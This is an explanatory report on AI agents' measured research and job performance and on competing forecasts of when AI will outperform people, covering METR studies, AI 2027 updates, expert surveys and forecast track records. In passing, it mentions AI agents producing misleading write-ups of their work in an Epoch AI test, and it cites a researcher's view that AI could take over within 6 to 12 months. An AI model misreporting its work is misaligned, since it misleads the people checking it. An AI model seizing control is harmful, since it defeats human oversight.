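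### From test scores to useful work

The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes how AI companies currently divide research work between AI agents and people. Agents write code, fix infrastructure and run experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged by type of task from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users.

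These are real tasks, which is an advantage over a benchmark, but OpenAI's researchers chose which ones to give the agents. The success rate understates progress if researchers delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks agents can do. Researchers don't finish everything they start either, and OpenAI gives no human success rate for comparison.

A 46 percent success rate does not mean that the agents save 46 percent of the time, because someone has to check their work. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and instructing it and checking the result takes c hours. If the person has to start again whenever the agent fails, the average time is

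c + (1 − p) × h

Delegating a task saves time only if giving instructions and checking the result take less time than the AI's success rate multiplied by the time a person would need to do the task. For a three-hour task, instructions and checking must take less than 83 minutes at October's success rate, compared with 41 minutes at March's. The calculation assumes that the person catches every bad result. Misleading write-ups like those in Epoch AI's test make bad results harder to catch and can cancel the saving.

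A test score can also understate an agent's value. A failed attempt may contain useful code, and an agent can work overnight or try a task that nobody would otherwise have time for. A model that does worse work than an expert may still be the better choice if it costs a thirtieth as much and the work doesn't have to be excellent.

Tests on whole paid projects come closer to measuring how well AI can do a job. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index* (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Half had taken more than about 11 hours. Human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of the projects. Its failures included corrupted files, missing parts and work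 of amateur quality.

That result is more than a year old, and agents have improved too much since then for it to reflect what they can do now. But Hong found that two leading models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, which suggests that a gap remains.

In METR's study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. With AI they took 19 percent longer, yet afterward they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The models of the time already did well on programming benchmarks, but the programmers knew their projects well, held the code to high standards and spent a lot of time reviewing and correcting what the AI wrote.

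METR began a larger experiment later that year and reported early results in February 2026. Programmers from the first study now took about 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals included zero. Many participants had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the true time saving was likely larger than measured.

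## Forecasts of when AI will outperform people

Published forecasts of when AI will outperform people range from 2027 to the next century. Much of the spread is due to forecasters predicting different events, from AI that can do an AI researcher's work to AI that is better than people at almost everything.

### Parameters and synapses

The human brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, which is about 36 times Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters. At the model's launch, a Moonshot AI representative likened parameters to synapses and said that having nearly 3 trillion parameters lets the model know more and think more deeply, according to CCTV Finance's *2.8万亿，全球最大的开源模型来了* (2026).

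A 36-fold increase takes about 5.2 doublings. At the average pace since GPT-3, one doubling every 18.5 months, the largest open model would match the brain's synapse count in eight years, around mid-2034. At the pace of 2018 to 2020, it would take about a year. Some estimates put the number of synapses at 10¹⁵, which would add five years at the slower pace. The number of active parameters has fallen since GPT-3, so on that trend it would never reach the synapse count.

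A model with more parameters than the brain has synapses would show very little about when AI will outperform people. A parameter in a finished model is one fixed number, while a synapse changes with use and responds to the timing of signals and to the chemistry around it. Nobody knows how many parameters it would take to imitate a synapse. Parameter counts aren't even a reliable way to rank language models, since DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash outperformed a model with almost three times as many parameters.

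### What the brain suggests about compute

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computation the brain does. One method multiplied the number of signals that reach synapses each second by the number of operations needed to imitate each response. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, powerful enough hardware has been on sale for years and the difficulty is in training.

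Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. The lowest benchmark was the computation a human brain does in its first 32 years, about 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds). The highest was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave more weight to estimates in between, which combined the brain's computing speed with scaling laws for neural networks, and then projected when a developer could afford the training.

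The lowest and highest benchmarks are 17 orders of magnitude apart. Even if training compute kept growing fivefold a year, going from one to the other would take 24 years, so the brain comparison gives little indication of when AI will outperform people. Developers have already passed the lower benchmark. By this reckoning, Grok 4's training used about 500 times as much compute as a human childhood and youth, but the model did not replace people at most jobs.

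Cotra's median date for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution was about 2050. Two years later, Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because Cotra had come to think that automating AI research would be enough to bring about the rest of the change. In 2026, Cotra admitted underestimating AI's abilities again.

### AI 2027 and the models that followed

Aschenbrenner's forecast extended trends in effective compute. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned similar trends into a detailed story in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. They called 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. A median can be later than the most likely year because such AI could be delayed by decades but could not arrive before the forecast was made. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland,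 a co-author, explained that the story's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

Their organization, the AI Futures Project, has since replaced the original calculations with a model that forecasts several milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
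- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The last milestone is close to what Amodei predicted, though it leaves out physical work.

These forecasts have moved a lot. During 2025, Lifland's median for the last milestone slipped from 2031 to 2035. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because METR's time horizons had grown faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

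Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to be an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now put more weight on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for an automated coder.

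The starting value for the uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound was 1.04, from METR's experiment with programmers. With that value, the same calculation gives 44 months, ending in 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave almost the same date, but the forecasters had chosen the inputs for all three extrapolations. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

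### From a week's work to a month's

A time-horizon forecast needs a starting value, a target and a doubling time. The newest rough figure for the 50 percent time horizon is 40 hours, for models released around September 2026. A working month, about 167 hours, is 2.1 doublings away. The table also shows the result of starting from 16 hours, which METR considered in May to be the longest horizon its tasks could measure reliably.

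| Horizon in September 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Spring 2027 | Late 2027 |
| 16 hours | September 2027 | Late summer 2028 |

All four dates are close because the target is close. They apply only to tasks like METR's, and forecasts depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50 percent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. Its forecast for the 90 percent horizon on the same tasks is only hours or days.

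For distant targets, a small change in the pace makes a big difference. The 80 percent horizon reached about three hours in April 2026, and Kokotajlo's requirement of a working year, or 2,000 hours, is 9.4 doublings further on. Suppose the first doubling takes four months:

| Each later doubling takes | Time to reach one working year | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the one before | 25 months | May 2028 |
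| The same time | 38 months | Mid-2029 |
| 10% more time than the one before | 58 months | Early 2031 |

The data are too noisy to tell these cases apart. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the setting for this effect could move the AI Futures Model's forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model, which has 8 settings instead of 33, implies that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032.

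Time horizons could double more slowly if developers run short of chips, money or text. Nesov projects that growth in training compute will fall from nearly fourfold a year to about 2.2-fold after 2028. If time horizons depended on training compute alone, their doubling time would then rise from the current 3.6 months to about six. This slowdown would come too late to affect the projection above for month-long tasks, but it could delay by years AI that needs far longer horizons.

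### If AI speeds up its own research

Doublings could also come faster if AI does more of the research that improves AI. METR's report on Anthropic, which put the company's progress at about twice the historical rate, persuaded several forecasters that this has begun.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's findings to mean that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model put the chance of this happening by November 2026 below 4 percent. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and their estimates of the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Their forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they strongly recommend one.

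They compared several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

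The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment did. The February date comes from selecting the model's most extreme runs after actual events had differed from its predictions. Adding a second condition, a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May, makes the forecast later.

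Others revised their views in the same weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks progress could become very rapid very soon and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz also lists many skeptics. Most of these people were reacting to the same METR report, so their changes of mind are not independent evidence.

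### Surveys, panels and company targets

The largest survey of AI researchers is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, with 2,778 participants. Some of them estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Others estimated when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

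An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Researchers' answers about when machines will do each differed by 69 years, which shows that many had no settled forecast. People's answers also tend to imply later dates when they are asked how probable an event is by a certain year than when they are asked for the year in which it reaches a certain probability.

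The published dates also depend on statistical choices. Each researcher gave only three pairs of year and probability for a milestone. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts must fit a full curve to each set of three and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts called LEAP. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* first reported that the experts saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the question had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that reality most resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose that scenario, and the rest a slower one, thinks there is no chance that a majority will choose it. The institute corrected the wording after a forum writer criticized it.

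Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict when a single AI system will be able to pass a long Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions. In December 2024, their median forecast was about 2031. Because assembling the car is a physical task, AI could surpass people at all office work years before a system meets all of these criteria.

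People who build AI expect more from it than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of Anthropic's staff and 39 percent of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current job by then. Anthropic's employees see new models early and use them heavily, but they chose to work at a company whose value depends on AI succeeding, and their jobs involve a lot of programming.

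Companies also publicly announce targets, which show what they are trying to do but not how likely they think they are to succeed. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Which forecasts were too slow and which too fast

Most forecasts have underestimated how fast AI test results would improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

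| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, August 2025: FrontierMath score | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, August 2025: LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
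| AI researchers, December 2024: solving a famous open math problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The worst forecast was the last one, from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. AI reached the milestone about 28 years before their median date. Todd also forecast poorly, giving a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

Todd names two mistakes behind the slow forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a hard test as tiny, although such a rise can take about as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent.

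Forecasts of dramatic changes in the world have more often been too early. AI Forecast Ledger (2026), a website without named authors, counts four of five settled predictions as misses. The misses include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code that year. The site also counts Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss, although that depends on what counts as joining. It deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its 20 percent success rate doesn't measure the accuracy of forecasters in general. Todd, like most forecasters, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

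*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but it was closer than most forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August they put it at 70 to 90 percent. Revenue exceeded the prediction, with the leading company earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September 2026 instead of $38 billion. The scenario wrongly predicted that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026.

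Even people who follow the data closely can misjudge a single year. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen good arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Progress was much faster the following year.

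Todd's comparison covers a period when progress sped up, so forecasts that extended older trends were bound to be too slow. If growth in compute slows after 2028, extending past trends will produce forecasts that are too fast. The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently ruled out rapid progress, but it gives little reason to correct every new forecast by a fixed amount.

### The case against extrapolation

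Skeptics can accept the measured trends and still doubt that AI will soon outperform experts in every field. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) follows an earlier article in which Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings about Anthropic. But those findings concern AI research, where experiments run on computers and often produce a score. To outperform experts in every field, AI may need data that takes time to collect in the outside world, such as results from a clinical trial that follows patients for five years. A faster AI researcher can't necessarily speed up that collection.

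The AI Futures Model treats the step from superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as one more milestone in AI research. Its defenders could argue that better researchers might find ways to learn from much less data, as people do, or to practice in simulations. This is possible, but METR's evidence does not test it. Lifland thinks that accounting for data properly would probably make the forecast dates slightly later.

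Tadepalli also objects that Anthropic may have sped up because it had more compute for experiments. In that case, the speedup would fade as growth in the chip supply slowed, instead of reinforcing itself. METR's investigators attribute perhaps 80 percent of the speedup to AI, though largely on redacted evidence.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is skeptical that AI will improve itself in a runaway process. Whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI doubles the speed of research but each further gain takes twice as much research as the last, progress would be no faster than before. If the difficulty rises more slowly than AI's contribution, progress accelerates. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to settle the question, and a limited supply of compute for experiments could hold back even very capable AI systems doing research.

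Skeptics have a weaker argument when they say the trends must end soon because all exponential growth ends, since this doesn't establish when the trends will end. People who expected benchmark progress to stall in 2025 were wrong. A month-long time horizon is only about two doublings away, so a skeptic who predicts a stop before then needs to identify a specific obstacle that will take effect within the next year or so. The known limits on chips, power and text mostly take effect later.

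The argument is much stronger against forecasts that AI will outperform people at everything. The trend data include few tasks like open-ended research, at which models have done badly. Extending a straight line through the measured tasks can't show when models will outperform people at the unmeasured ones.
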